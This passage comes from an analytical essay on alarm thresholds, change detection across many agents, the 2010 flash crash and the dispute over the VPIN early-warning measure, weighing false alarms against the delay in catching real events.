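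Suppose that a needless halt costs *F* and that a halt in a real emergency prevents a loss of *L*. If the probability of danger is *p*, halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and an expected benefit of *pL*. It is worthwhile when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *L*).

If needlessly halting an agent marketplace costs $1 million and a needed halt saves $10 million, the supervisor should halt it only when the probability of danger exceeds about 9%. An alarm that is right 1% of the time doesn't meet that threshold. But if a needless brief pause costs $10,000 and a needed one saves the same $10 million, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the supervisor should pause at every such alarm even though 99 out of 100 pauses will be needless. This is the argument for giving short pauses, such as the five-second one in futures trading during the 2010 flash crash, a more sensitive trigger than long halts.

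A pause may not prevent the loss by itself, but it gives the supervisor time to find out more. Suppose that each pause allows a second check with the same error rates as the first, and that the two checks' errors are independent. In the million periods above, the second check would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Nearly half of the confirmed alarms would be real, well above the 9% needed for a full halt. This result depends heavily on independence, because a second check that uses the same data will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. And if the periods are minutes, there will be 14 or 15 pauses a day, which may do more harm in total than the effect of a single pause suggests.

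Statisticians have long recommended graded responses of this kind. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a scheme in which the monitor first responds to an alarm by collecting data as fast as possible, and the process stops only if the alarm persists. Xie lists milder responses for AI systems, including an audit, a human review or the suspension of one feature. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring them all makes the monitor useless.

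The simple rule above treats the decision as a single choice, but a supervisor can also wait for the next observation. In the 1960s Shiryaev solved a version of this problem in which the supervisor wants to minimise

(probability of a false alarm) + *λ* × (average delay),

where *λ* is the cost of one period's delay relative to that of a false alarm. As Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain, if the change is equally likely to begin in any period that it hasn't begun already, the best policy is again to sound the alarm when the probability that it has happened passes a fixed level. Costlier delays lower that level. Unlike the basic cumulative-sum test, this method takes the base rate into account from the start, but someone has to estimate the base rate first. That is difficult for events that have hardly ever happened.

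Shiryaev's formula assigns the same harm to every period of delay, which is unrealistic for a cascade. Poor studied harm that grows by a constant factor, *β*, in each period, and found that the best test adds ln *β* to the running total at every observation. If the harm doubles every ten minutes and observations arrive every minute, this adds about 0.07 each time. In the example of a one-standard-deviation shift, the total then falls on average by 0.43 per observation in normal times instead of 0.5, so the alarm is easier to set off. If the harm grows at the same rate but observations arrive only every ten minutes, the test adds 0.69 each time, and the total tends to rise even when nothing is wrong, so the monitor would keep raising false alarms.

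### Watching many agents at once

If a supervisor runs a separate test on each of 1,000 agents, and each test gives one false alarm per 1,000 observations, each new round of observations will produce about one false alarm. To cut the total to one per 1,000 rounds, the supervisor must lower each test's rate to one per million observations. By the law, detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes 28 observations instead of 14. The extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, but for faint shifts it is over 1,000 observations.

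The supervisor may instead care about the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Ten false alarms are tolerable if another 190 are real. Controlling this rate works best when real problems are fairly common. If nothing dangerous ever happens, every alarm is false, and Halme and Koivunen point out that a guarantee covering this case leads to very long delays. Existing methods with this guarantee raise their thresholds over time, so they are especially slow to detect a change that comes late.

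Testing agents separately is also a poor way to detect collective dynamics. Suppose that 100 independent agents all shift by a tenth of a standard deviation. By Siegmund's approximation, a test that raises one false alarm per 1,000 observations would take about 240 observations to detect the shift in any one agent. The average of the 100 agents has a tenth of a single agent's standard deviation, so the same shift is a full standard deviation of the average, and the same test on the average would detect it after about 10 observations.

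The advantage of averaging shrinks quickly when agents respond to the same news or run on the same model. If every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.1, the delay predicted by the law rises from 14 observations to about 150. Averaging is also the wrong method if only a few agents change, since the rest dilute the signal. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 data streams and found that the methods that were fastest when one stream changed lost their advantage as more streams changed. A supervisor may therefore have to run several kinds of test at once, which again adds false alarms.

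Some changes don't appear in any single agent's record. Each agent may trade as much as before and at similar prices while pairs of agents begin to move together. To detect this, the supervisor has to test the relationship between the agents in each pair, and 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. To keep the total to one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, the supervisor can allow each pair only about one per 500 million rounds. If each observation carries as much information as in the one-standard-deviation example, the delay is about 40 observations, compared with 14 for a single test. There are far more groups of three or more, so a supervisor who doesn't know which agents might be working together can't test every combination.

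## What could observers see during the 2010 flash crash?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes, then recovered within the next ten. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was about 9% below the previous day's close, and about 200 shares and funds had briefly lost nearly all their value. Investigators of this "flash crash" found no sign of hacking or a mistyped order, so they had to explain how traders who were each doing more or less what they intended could together cause it.

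### The fall in the futures market

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000, and its price moved in steps ("ticks") of a quarter of an index point. The E-mini traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which therefore had a complete record of trading. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses the exchange's audit trail. The public could see only the trades and the orders at the ten nearest price levels on either side, without traders' names.

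Before the crash, investors already feared that Greece would default on its debts. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the VIX, a measure of how much traders expect share prices to swing, had risen 22.5% since the opening, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The report is by the CFTC, which supervises US futures trading, and the SEC, which supervises share trading.

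Buyers were also withdrawing. Berman (2010), who worked on the inquiry at the SEC, reports in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the E-mini's order book held offers to buy about 100,000 contracts across all prices in the morning. By mid-afternoon it held fewer than 50,000.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The program it used was set to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking.

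Pacing a sale by volume makes sense if high volume means many buyers. Over the three previous days, the market had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed well over two hours. It took 19 minutes because volume from 2:30 to 3:00 was ten times its normal level, as the CFTC's chairman testified at the U.S. Senate hearing *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). Much of this volume came from short-term traders passing the same contracts among themselves. Each of those trades allowed the program to sell more in the next minute, even though no new buyers had arrived.

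Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Intermediaries buy and sell all day but hold few contracts at any moment and almost none at the end of the day. They classed the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 180 slower accounts, as market makers. None was obliged to keep trading. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the market makers never more than 1,500, so their combined inventory stayed below 6,000. They could hold contracts briefly until a buyer arrived, but 75,000 contracts were far more than they could take on.

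As prices fell, investors who were cutting their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than other investors bought. Most of these extra contracts went to traders who were probably selling the equivalent shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

By 2:40 the order book held offers to buy only about 15,000 contracts, and at 2:45:28 it held offers for fewer than 1,050. Shortly before that, the high-frequency traders had quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price had dropped further.

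Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, described the last second to Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. At 2:45:27 the E-mini was trading just under 1,070. Several traders sold, taking the price down to 1,062. That triggered a stop order, which becomes an order to trade only when the price reaches a set level. The order sold 150 contracts and pushed the price to 1,058.25, which triggered a second stop order for another 150 and took the price to 1,056.

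The price fell 12.75 points, or 51 ticks, in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, the best price level held about 500 contracts on average. If the next levels held similar amounts, the same sales would normally have moved the price by two or three ticks.

### Five seconds without trading

At this point the exchange's system paused the market. The pause is a kind of circuit breaker, but it responds to the fall that is about to happen, which the exchange can calculate because it holds the stop orders. It works in four steps:

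1. A trade moves the price to a level at which stop orders come into force.
2. The system works out the prices at which these orders would trade. If they would go outside a set range, 6 index points (24 ticks) either way for the E-mini, it stops matching buyers with sellers.
3. For five seconds nobody can trade. Traders can still cancel or change their orders and enter new ones, except orders to trade at any price.
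4. An auction like the one that opens each trading day sets a single starting price, and normal trading resumes.

The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes. CME Group credits the pause with the recovery because it gave buyers time to respond. This is plausible, but one episode can't establish it. By Duffy's own account, several firms were buying again at 1,056, apparently just before trading stopped. The mutual fund's program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell soon narrowed, but the five nearest price levels still held far fewer orders than before, according to the FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*. The CFTC and SEC's joint advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well on the day but that five seconds might be too short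 after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The pause came 13 minutes and 28 seconds after the sale began, which was late for an alarm. The price had already dropped by more than 70 points since two o'clock without triggering it, because the trigger depends on how the next few stop orders would move the price, not on how far the market has already fallen. Once triggered, the pause took effect immediately because no person had to approve it, and that probably made up for some of the delay in the futures market. The pause could not directly help shares, which traded elsewhere.

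### Why single stocks kept falling

All 30 companies in the Dow reached their lowest prices after the futures pause had begun, Walmart one second after and Kraft two and a half minutes after. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15, 36% below its 2:40 price, when the E-mini had already been recovering for more than a minute and a half. The CFTC and SEC found that about 86% of US-listed securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 prices. But between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

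One explanation is that the same share traded on many venues at once, with no common pause. When a share's price moved too fast, the New York Stock Exchange slowed or briefly stopped trading in it so that buyers could come forward, but other venues kept trading it. Orders that could not trade immediately in New York went to those venues, which often had fewer buyers. A sale that would hardly have moved the price in New York could use up the few good bids on a smaller venue and then trade at whatever lower bids remained.

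In some cases, shares sold at "stub quotes", which were offers to buy at absurd prices such as one cent. Market makers had to quote a price at all times, and some did so with offers they never expected anyone to accept. Automatic orders to sell at any price, many of them stop orders from small investors, reached these offers once the realistic ones had gone.

Duffy told Congress that the New York slow-downs had made the fall in some shares worse. CME Group had an interest in this explanation because it placed the fault in other companies' markets. In May 2010 the CFTC and SEC were undecided and also noted the opposite view, that the slow-downs attracted buyers and softened the fall.

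Berman's evidence gives less support to Duffy's explanation. SEC staff interviewed the firms that normally stood ready to buy, including many that had taken part in the trades at absurd prices. The firms said the slow-downs had not prevented them from trading, though the large number of slow-downs had worried them as a sign of trouble. They said they had stopped buying because prices were moving so fast that they suspected faulty data, and because many of them had hit their own limits on risk or losses. These answers are fairly credible, because blaming the exchanges would have been more comfortable.

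Coordination also seems to have failed among the trading firms. Many had their own automatic pauses, which began at different times and under different conditions. Berman compares the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people can't see the field. Each pause protected the firm that used it but left fewer buyers for everyone else. Procter & Gamble's shares were already down 23% in the minute before their low, and Berman estimates that about $25 million of buying could have stopped the fall there.

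The US stock market also had a market-wide circuit breaker, with triggers at falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, but it was not triggered. Duffy points out that only the 20% trigger applied at that time of day. The Dow would have had to fall to about 8,700 to halt trading, and its low was 9,872.57, a fall of about 9.2%. An average of 30 companies was also a poor measure of this kind of damage, since a few shares could collapse while the index fell by less than 10%.

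### Did one sale cause the crash?

The two agencies' final report, published on 30 September 2010, described the mutual fund's sale as the trigger. CME Group objected the next day, arguing that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was under way. During the last three and a half minutes of the fall, the steepest part, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. The company added that the sale was a legitimate hedge and that other traders didn't know how large it was.

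Volume is a misleading measure here because much of it came from intermediaries who bought contracts and sold them again within minutes. Their trades added to the total without providing lasting buyers for the contracts the fund wanted to sell. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, roughly six times the most the intermediaries ever held at once. That was also about equal to the whole gap between investors' selling and buying while the price fell. Without the program, investors' selling and buying might have roughly balanced, although some buyers probably came only because the price had dropped.

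CME Group's stronger point is that other traders did more than 95% of the selling in the last three and a half minutes. Berman replied that the investigators had never expected each piece of the sale to coincide with a drop in price. They thought the sale changed how other traders behaved, and that the effect took several minutes to spread through the market. That explanation fits the timing, but nobody can confirm it by rerunning the afternoon without the sale.

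Other researchers have disputed the details. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the data company Nanex believed the fund's program had only placed offers and waited for buyers, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were to sell immediately at the market price. Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that the usual link between the E-mini and the main fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from absorbing sales in the other. US authorities pointed to another possible cause in 2015, when they charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake sell orders that day.

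The sale probably did set off the crash, but only because the market was already fragile. According to the CFTC and SEC, the same fund company and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. On 6 May, by contrast, the number of buy orders had halved before the sale began, and the program sold faster as trading volume rose. To prevent the crash, a supervisor would have had to notice how the sale and the shortage of buyers combined.

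### What would have raised an alarm?

After the crash, CME Group staff reviewed the firms that had traded most between 2:00 and 3:00, which was in effect a test of monitoring traders individually. Staff knew the firms' identities and had their full records, and they concluded that nothing was anomalous about the firms' strategies or the amount they traded. The exchange had an interest in that conclusion, but a statistical test by Kirilenko and colleagues largely supports it for the high-frequency traders.

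The test asks how each group's inventory normally moves with the price, and whether that relation changed in the crash. For every second of trading from 3 to 6 May, up to 3:08 p.m. on the last day, it fits the equation

Δ*y*ₜ = *α* + *φ*Δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + *δy*ₜ₋₁ + *β*₀Δ*p*ₜ + *β*₁Δ*p*ₜ₋₁ + … + *β*₂₀Δ*p*ₜ₋₂₀ + *ε*ₜ.

Here *y* is the number of contracts the group holds, Δ*y*ₜ is the change in that number during second *t*, Δ*p*ₜ is the price change in ticks, and *ε*ₜ is the part of Δ*y*ₜ that the other terms don't explain. *β*₀ measures how the group trades in the same second as a price move, and the later coefficients measure its reaction up to 20 seconds afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues let every coefficient differ during the fall and during the recovery. The table gives the results for *β*₀ as the net number of contracts each group traded for every tick the price fell.

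| | Rest of the four days | During the fall | During the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | Sold 31 | Sold 33 | Bought 9 |
| Slower market makers | Bought 15 | Bought 1 | Bought 1 |

The high-frequency traders sold into falling prices on 6 May, as they did on ordinary days. Their behaviour also fits a strategy of trading just before the price changes. On the three earlier days they accounted for about 34% of the immediate sales at the best price on offer, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before that price dropped. On 6 May the figures were 26% and 39%, a similar pattern, though the same behaviour had different consequences once the other buyers had left. A monitor that compared these traders with their own usual behaviour would probably have raised no alarm during the fall, even though they were among the busiest in the market and their selling coincided with some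 of its sharpest drops.

The slower market makers normally bought when the price fell, which helped to steady it. During the crash, they almost stopped buying in the same second as a price fall. Their reactions over the following seconds also changed, and the changes roughly cancelled out, so Kirilenko and colleagues think their response shifted to later seconds. A response a few seconds later is not much help in a market that fell 51 ticks in half a second.

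This contrast is the study's most useful finding for outside monitors, but it has limits. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change of up to about 15 contracts per tick in the high-frequency traders' behaviour. The equation explains only about 2% of the second-by-second variation in the high-frequency traders' inventories and less than 4% for the market makers, which would make it a weak basis for a live alarm. It also treats each group as a whole, so one firm could have changed its behaviour without affecting the result much. The researchers detected the market makers' change with data from the entire fall, whereas a live monitor would have needed to detect it in the first few minutes.

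High-frequency traders in shares were less consistent. Berman reports that the 17 firms he examined went from roughly neutral to net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45, much like the rest of the market. Their activity dropped sharply only after 2:45, after the futures price had reached its low.

A monitor could easily have picked out only one account, the mutual fund's. Nine of the ten most active accounts on each side of the E-mini market both bought and sold, while the fund only sold, and its sale was the largest change in any trader's daily position since the start of the year. A supervisor with the audit trail could have set an alarm for sales of that size, but it would have gone off only when the sale reached its full size at 2:51, after the low. To go off before the low, the alarm would have needed a threshold below the 35,000 contracts that the fund had sold by then, and it would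 also have gone off for other large hedges, since hedges normally involve one-sided selling.

Monitors of the whole market would have had quite different results depending on what they measured:

| What the monitor watched | Who could see it | What it showed before the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Share index | Anyone | A bad day until about 2:40, then a fall of over 5% |
| Trading volume | Anyone | Far above normal, usually a sign of good liquidity |
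| Gap between best offers to buy and to sell | Subscribers to exchange data | One tick for most of the hour, then 26 ticks at 2:45:28 |
| Buy orders within about 0.1% of the current price | Subscribers to exchange data | Stable for most of the afternoon |
| All buy orders | The exchange | Half the morning's level by mid-afternoon, 15% at 2:40, 1% at 2:45 |

Only the last of these gave a clear warning before prices collapsed. Berman suspects that traders felt safe because they could still see plenty of orders near the current price. Each time the price dropped, the nearest levels looked normal while the orders further down were running out. An outsider with the public data feed would have had the same false impression, since its ten price levels cover only 2.5 index points. The exchange had the whole order book, but nobody seems to have been using total depth as an alarm.

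An alarm set to sound when buy orders fell to 15% of their morning level would have gone off at about 2:40, eight minutes after the sale began. That was five and a half minutes before the pause and about seven before Procter & Gamble's low. This would have been enough time for an automatic pause or for slowing down large selling programs, but probably not for regulators to telephone the firms involved. An alarm set at half the morning level would have gone off before the sale started.

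The investigators published data on this decline for only one day. Without data from ordinary afternoons, nobody can say how often an alarm based on it would be false. False alarms might be quite common when traders are nervous. The CFTC and SEC mention that the five-second pause was also triggered several times in the autumn of 2008, when market data showed similar conditions, and none of those episodes became a crash of the same speed and scope. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara later reported a different warning sign, abnormal order flow, in the hours before the crash.

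## Could trading data have warned of the crash beforehand?

The best-known claim that trading data could have given a warning is about VPIN, a measure of how one-sided trading has become. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2010) argued in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* that VPIN had captured a growing danger in the hours and days before the crash. If they were right, an outsider could have seen the warning using only the time, price and size of each trade, without the traders' names or the order book.

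The three also had a commercial interest in the measure. López de Prado ran high-frequency futures trading at the investment firm Tudor, which owns the VPIN trademark, and all three had applied for a patent on VPIN. They proposed a "VPIN contract" that market makers could use to manage risk.

### How VPIN works

VPIN stands for "volume-synchronised probability of informed trading". Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, such as someone who expects bad news and sells to them just before the price falls. Easley and colleagues call such order flow toxic, and they expect market makers to withdraw if there is too much of it.

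In their model, news arrives in a fraction *α* of periods and brings informed orders at a rate *μ*, either all buys or all sells. Uninformed buyers and uninformed sellers each arrive at a rate *ε* in every period. Informed traders therefore place a share *αμ*/(*αμ* + 2*ε*) of all orders. Nobody can observe these rates, but uninformed buying and selling should roughly cancel out, so the gap between total buying and total selling is an estimate of *αμ*.

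The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the record of trades into buckets of equal volume, *V*. For the E-mini, *V* is about 40,000 contracts, a fiftieth of an average day's trading. A bucket may take hours to fill at night and less than a minute in a panic.
2. For each bucket, estimate how many contracts traded because a buyer accepted a seller's price (*B*) and how many because a seller accepted a buyer's price (*S*).
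3. Take the difference between *B* and *S*, ignoring its sign, and divide it by *V*. This gives an imbalance between 0 and 1.
4. Average the imbalances of the last 50 buckets:

VPIN = (|*B*₁ − *S*₁| + |*B*₂ − *S*₂| + … + |*B*₅₀ − *S*₅₀|) / (50*V*).

Estimating *B* and *S* is the difficult part, because ordinary trade data don't show which side initiated a trade. The original version of VPIN applied a "tick rule" to each minute. If the price rose during a minute, all contracts traded in it counted as buying, and if the price fell, as selling. A minute with no price change got the same label as the one before.

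Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, replaced this with "bulk" classification, which splits each minute's volume into buying and selling based on the size of the price change. If the price doesn't change, half the volume counts as buying. If it rises by one standard deviation, about 84% counts as buying, and if it falls by the same amount, about 16% does.

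The two rules can give quite different answers. Suppose that a small bucket of 1,000 contracts fills in three minutes:

| Minute | Contracts | Price change | Buying by the tick rule | Buying by the bulk rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | Up one standard deviation | 300 | 252 |
| 2 | 500 | Down one standard deviation | 0 | 80 |
| 3 | 200 | None | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 300 | 432 |

The tick rule counts 300 as buying and 700 as selling, so the imbalance is 0.40. The bulk rule gives 432 and 568, an imbalance of only 0.14. If two other buckets had tick-rule imbalances of 0.10 and 0.70, the average of the three would be 0.40. This average doesn't depend on whether buying or selling is larger in each bucket. A bucket of pure buying followed by one of pure selling gives a VPIN of 1, even though buying and selling are equal overall.

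### Was VPIN at a record before the crash?

*Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) quotes the original paper as claiming that VPIN was in the top 10% of its readings by 11:55 a.m. New York time on 6 May and in the top 5% by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the mutual fund began its sale, VPIN had supposedly reached its highest level in the E-mini's history.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010. They found much the same rise on 6 May, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. But tick-rule VPIN had exceeded that level on 26 earlier days, 4.3% of the days in the data before the crash. The bulk version had exceeded its own level just before the crash on 49 earlier days, 8.1%. Tick-rule VPIN set a record on 6 May, but only after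 the crash was over.

An unlucky choice of starting point doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. VPIN depends slightly on where the first bucket begins, so Andersen and Bondarenko calculated it for 6 May from 400 different starting points. At 2:30 p.m. the tick-rule values ranged from 0.52 to 0.56, and none was a record.

The table uses these counts to show how useful an alarm would have been if a supervisor had set it at the level VPIN had reached by each of two times on 6 May. It allows one alarm per day and counts only 6 May as a real event. Andersen and Bondarenko give the number of earlier days for both times.

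| Alarm set at the level reached by | Version | Earlier days above that level | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:30 p.m. | Tick rule | 71 | 1 in 72 (1.4%) |
| 1:30 p.m. | Bulk | 189 | 1 in 190 (0.5%) |
| 2:30 p.m. | Tick rule | 26 | 1 in 27 (3.7%) |
| 2:30 p.m. | Bulk | 49 | 1 in 50 (2.0%) |

An extra hour of warning would have made false alarms two to four times as common. Even the best of these alarms would have been wrong 26 times out of 27. That is still better than picking a day at random from the same record, which would have had only about a one in 600 chance of landing on 6 May. But the calculation makes VPIN look better than it was, because the threshold was chosen after the crash to catch that one event.

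With the illustrative costs used earlier for an agent marketplace, an alarm that is right 3.7% of the time would justify a brief pause but not a full halt. But a five-second pause at 2:30 p.m. would have achieved nothing, because the large sale had not yet begun. More of the alarms would be right if the turbulent days of 2008 also counted as events, but VPIN would then be a warning of turbulence in general.

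Part of the dispute is about what counts as extreme. Easley and colleagues judge VPIN by its percentile among all past readings, and there are about 50 readings a day. Over 500 days, 250 readings will be in the top 1%, whether they all fall within five days or are spread over a hundred. In Andersen and Bondarenko's data, bulk VPIN entered its top 1% on 3.1% of days, or about eight times a year, and its top 10% on about 16% of days. Easley and colleagues had used the top 10% as an example of a trigger for a temporary trading halt, which would have meant a halt nearly every week.

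In their reply, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) accused the critics of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate" and said that independent research refuted them. They also argued that earlier isolated peaks were irrelevant, since VPIN had stayed in its top 1% for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko could not reproduce this result. They found that an hour before the crash, tick-rule VPIN was at its 95th percentile and bulk VPIN only at its 79th. Tick-rule VPIN had stayed above that level for at least an hour on 39 earlier days, and bulk VPIN on 131.

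The complaint about methodology is also weak, because the critics tested both versions. Their evidence on the alarm's track record is more convincing, because they used a complete list of trades, reproduced the general shape of the original results and counted the days on which the alarm would have sounded.

The VIX, a simpler index of expected price swings, also did better than VPIN on the day. By 2:00 p.m. the ratio of the VIX to its average over the previous 21 days was close to its 99th percentile, while bulk VPIN was at about its 80th. The high ratio shows that traders were unusually nervous, but not that a crash was minutes away. Andersen and Bondarenko plotted VPIN, volume and the VIX against later price swings and found no clear sign in any of them that volatility was about to rise sharply.

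### One-sided trading or just busy trading?

The more fundamental criticism is that VPIN mostly measures how fast people are trading. Each bucket contains a fixed number of contracts, but trades are classified as buying or selling one minute at a time. When trading speeds up, each bucket covers fewer minutes, so buying and selling minutes are less likely to cancel out. If a single minute fills the whole bucket, the tick rule gives an imbalance of 1 whatever the traders were doing.

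Andersen and Bondarenko illustrate this with a bucket of 1,000 contracts. They keep the same trades in the same order and change only the speed:

| Speed of trading | Normal | 2 times | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times | 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance by the tick rule | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

They also work out the imbalance when each minute has equal volume and a coin toss decides whether it counts as buying or selling. With *Q* minutes in a bucket, where *Q* is an even number, the expected imbalance is

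*Q*! / [2^*Q* × (*Q*/2)!²].

A typical daytime bucket covers about eight minutes, which gives a VPIN of 0.27. A two-minute bucket gives 0.5, so VPIN can nearly double without any change in the balance between buyers and sellers. From about 2:10 p.m. on 6 May, every bucket covered three minutes or less, and between 2:40 and 2:55 p.m. buckets filled in under a minute. These short buckets explain why tick-rule VPIN rose sharply during and after the crash, and they probably explain some of the rise before it.

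To separate trading speed from one-sided trading, Andersen and Bondarenko divided each bucket into blocks of equal volume instead of minutes. The new measure reached no unusual level on 6 May, and over the whole period it tended to be low when markets were volatile. If VPIN detected one-sided trading, the change should have made little difference.

They then tested how well each measure predicted the size of later price moves. The table gives the share of the variation that each one explains by itself.

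| Measure | Next bucket | Next 50 buckets (about a day) |
|---|---|---|
| VPIN, tick rule | 2% | 8% |
| VPIN, bulk | 11% | 39% |
| Trading volume over the previous day | 9% | 34% |
| VIX | 21% | 78% |

Tick-rule VPIN added almost nothing to predictions that already included volume and the VIX. The bulk version did better, but it infers imbalance from the size of recent price changes, and large price changes tend to follow other large ones. Any measure that reflects recent volatility will therefore predict future volatility to some extent.

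Easley and colleagues responded to the test with smaller blocks by arguing that it is hopeless to classify each trade correctly in modern markets, where traders split orders into many pieces and quotes change constantly. When they tried classifying individual trades, VPIN fell to unusually low levels just after the crash, while the market was rising by more than 4%. They thought it very unlikely that buying and selling had really been balanced then, so they blamed classification errors.

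Later evidence went against this reasonable suspicion. Andersen and Bondarenko compared the methods using data that identified which side initiated each trade. Measured over whole buckets, the tick rule applied to individual trades misclassified 2.3% of trades, and the one-minute bulk rule misclassified 8.3%. The bulk rule's errors grew when markets were volatile. Correct classification also produced the pattern that Easley and colleagues had dismissed as an error. *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* likewise concludes that VPIN predicts volatility only because volatility is already rising.

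The critics concede that toxic orders may themselves speed up trading, so a measure of speed could contain a real warning, but a supervisor might as well watch volume directly. They also found promise in a variation that keeps the sign of each imbalance when averaging, so that buying and selling buckets can cancel out. Its result hardly depends on where the first bucket begins. On 6 May this signed average showed selling pressure growing from about 1:00 p.m., with a striking increase just after 2:00 p.m. However, the signed average may add little to what the falling price already showed, and the critics did not test how often it would raise a false alarm.

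### How tuning cut the error rate from 20% to 2%

The independent research that Easley and colleagues cited came mainly from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility*, Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2013) calculated VPIN for 94 futures contracts, using about 3 billion trades from January 2007 to July 2012. They tried 16,000 combinations of six settings, such as the number of buckets per day and the alarm threshold. The median combination had a false-positive rate of about 20%, and the best about 7%.

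In *Parameter Analysis of the VPIN (Volume synchronized Probability of Informed Trading) Metric*, Song, Wu and Simon (2014) then used an optimisation program to find settings that lowered the rate to about 2%.

These figures look far better than one correct alarm in 27 because the test was much easier. An alarm began when VPIN rose past its threshold. The researchers then found the largest percentage change in price between any two moments in a fixed period after the alarm. They counted the alarm as true if this change was bigger than the average for randomly chosen periods of the same length. An alarm could therefore count as true even if the price moved only slightly more than average afterwards.

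The false-positive rate here is the share of alarms that were false. It doesn't include missed events, so a monitor could achieve a low rate by raising alarms only when the market was already in obvious turmoil. For E-mini futures, Wu and colleagues list alarms on 28 days. One is 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, and 21 are between late September and late November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, when markets were clearly volatile even without VPIN. If only the flash crash counts as a real event, one alarm day in 28 was right, which is close to the result from Andersen and Bondarenko's count.

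The 2% rate also depends on very short periods. In Song and colleagues' two best combinations, the period after the alarm covers less than 1% of an average day's trading, usually a matter of minutes. The optimiser reached different settings from different starting points, with error rates mostly between 3% and 5%. The researchers chose the settings and measured the error rates on the same records, so the rates would probably be higher on new data.

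Andersen and Bondarenko objected that the studies had no benchmark. Volatile periods cluster together, so almost any measure of current turbulence will predict above-average volatility. They tried the simplest alternative, raising an alarm whenever the volatility of the S&P 500 was itself high, without tuning any settings. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, 3.0% of alarms were false. The share fell to 1.2% at the 90th percentile and zero at the 95th. The comparison isn't quite fair, since they used one market and day-long periods, while the Berkeley researchers averaged over 94 markets. But it does show that a false-alarm rate of 7% is not impressive without a benchmark.

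Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2013) replied in *Testing VPIN on Big Data* that the zeros came from cases with no alarms, where the critics had wrongly treated zero divided by zero as zero. This is hard to accept, because about 5% of days lie above the 95th percentile by definition. The reply also does not address the 3.0% and 1.2% figures.

Wu and colleagues' other technical point is stronger. The critics had suggested that a 99th-percentile threshold would produce an alarm every two days on average if the readings were spread out. Wu and colleagues counted a run of high readings as a single alarm and found fewer than 20 per contract in five and a half years, so the number of alarms is manageable, at least with that threshold. They added that VPIN had given strong signals for some individual stocks more than an hour before the flash crash, although this again concerns a single known event.

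The two sides also argued about whether the laboratory's work was independent, because López de Prado was affiliated with the laboratory. Wu and colleagues answered that a CFTC commissioner had suggested the work more than a year before López de Prado joined, and that he had no direct part in the papers. Yet in the larger study they thanked him for help without which they could not have started or finished it. Their support is therefore less independent than Easley and colleagues implied, though that doesn't make their calculations wrong.

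### Do tipping points give general warnings?

VPIN was designed for markets, but Scheffer and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed warning signs that might apply to many kinds of system, including lakes, climates and financial markets. Some systems have a tipping point, at which a small change in conditions causes a sudden shift to a different state. As such a system slowly approaches that point, the forces that return it to normal weaken, so it takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

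A simple model shows how an outsider could detect this. Suppose that a fraction *a* of any deviation from normal remains after one period, and that random shocks with variance *s*² keep arriving. The variance of the deviations is then

*s*² / (1 − *a*²).

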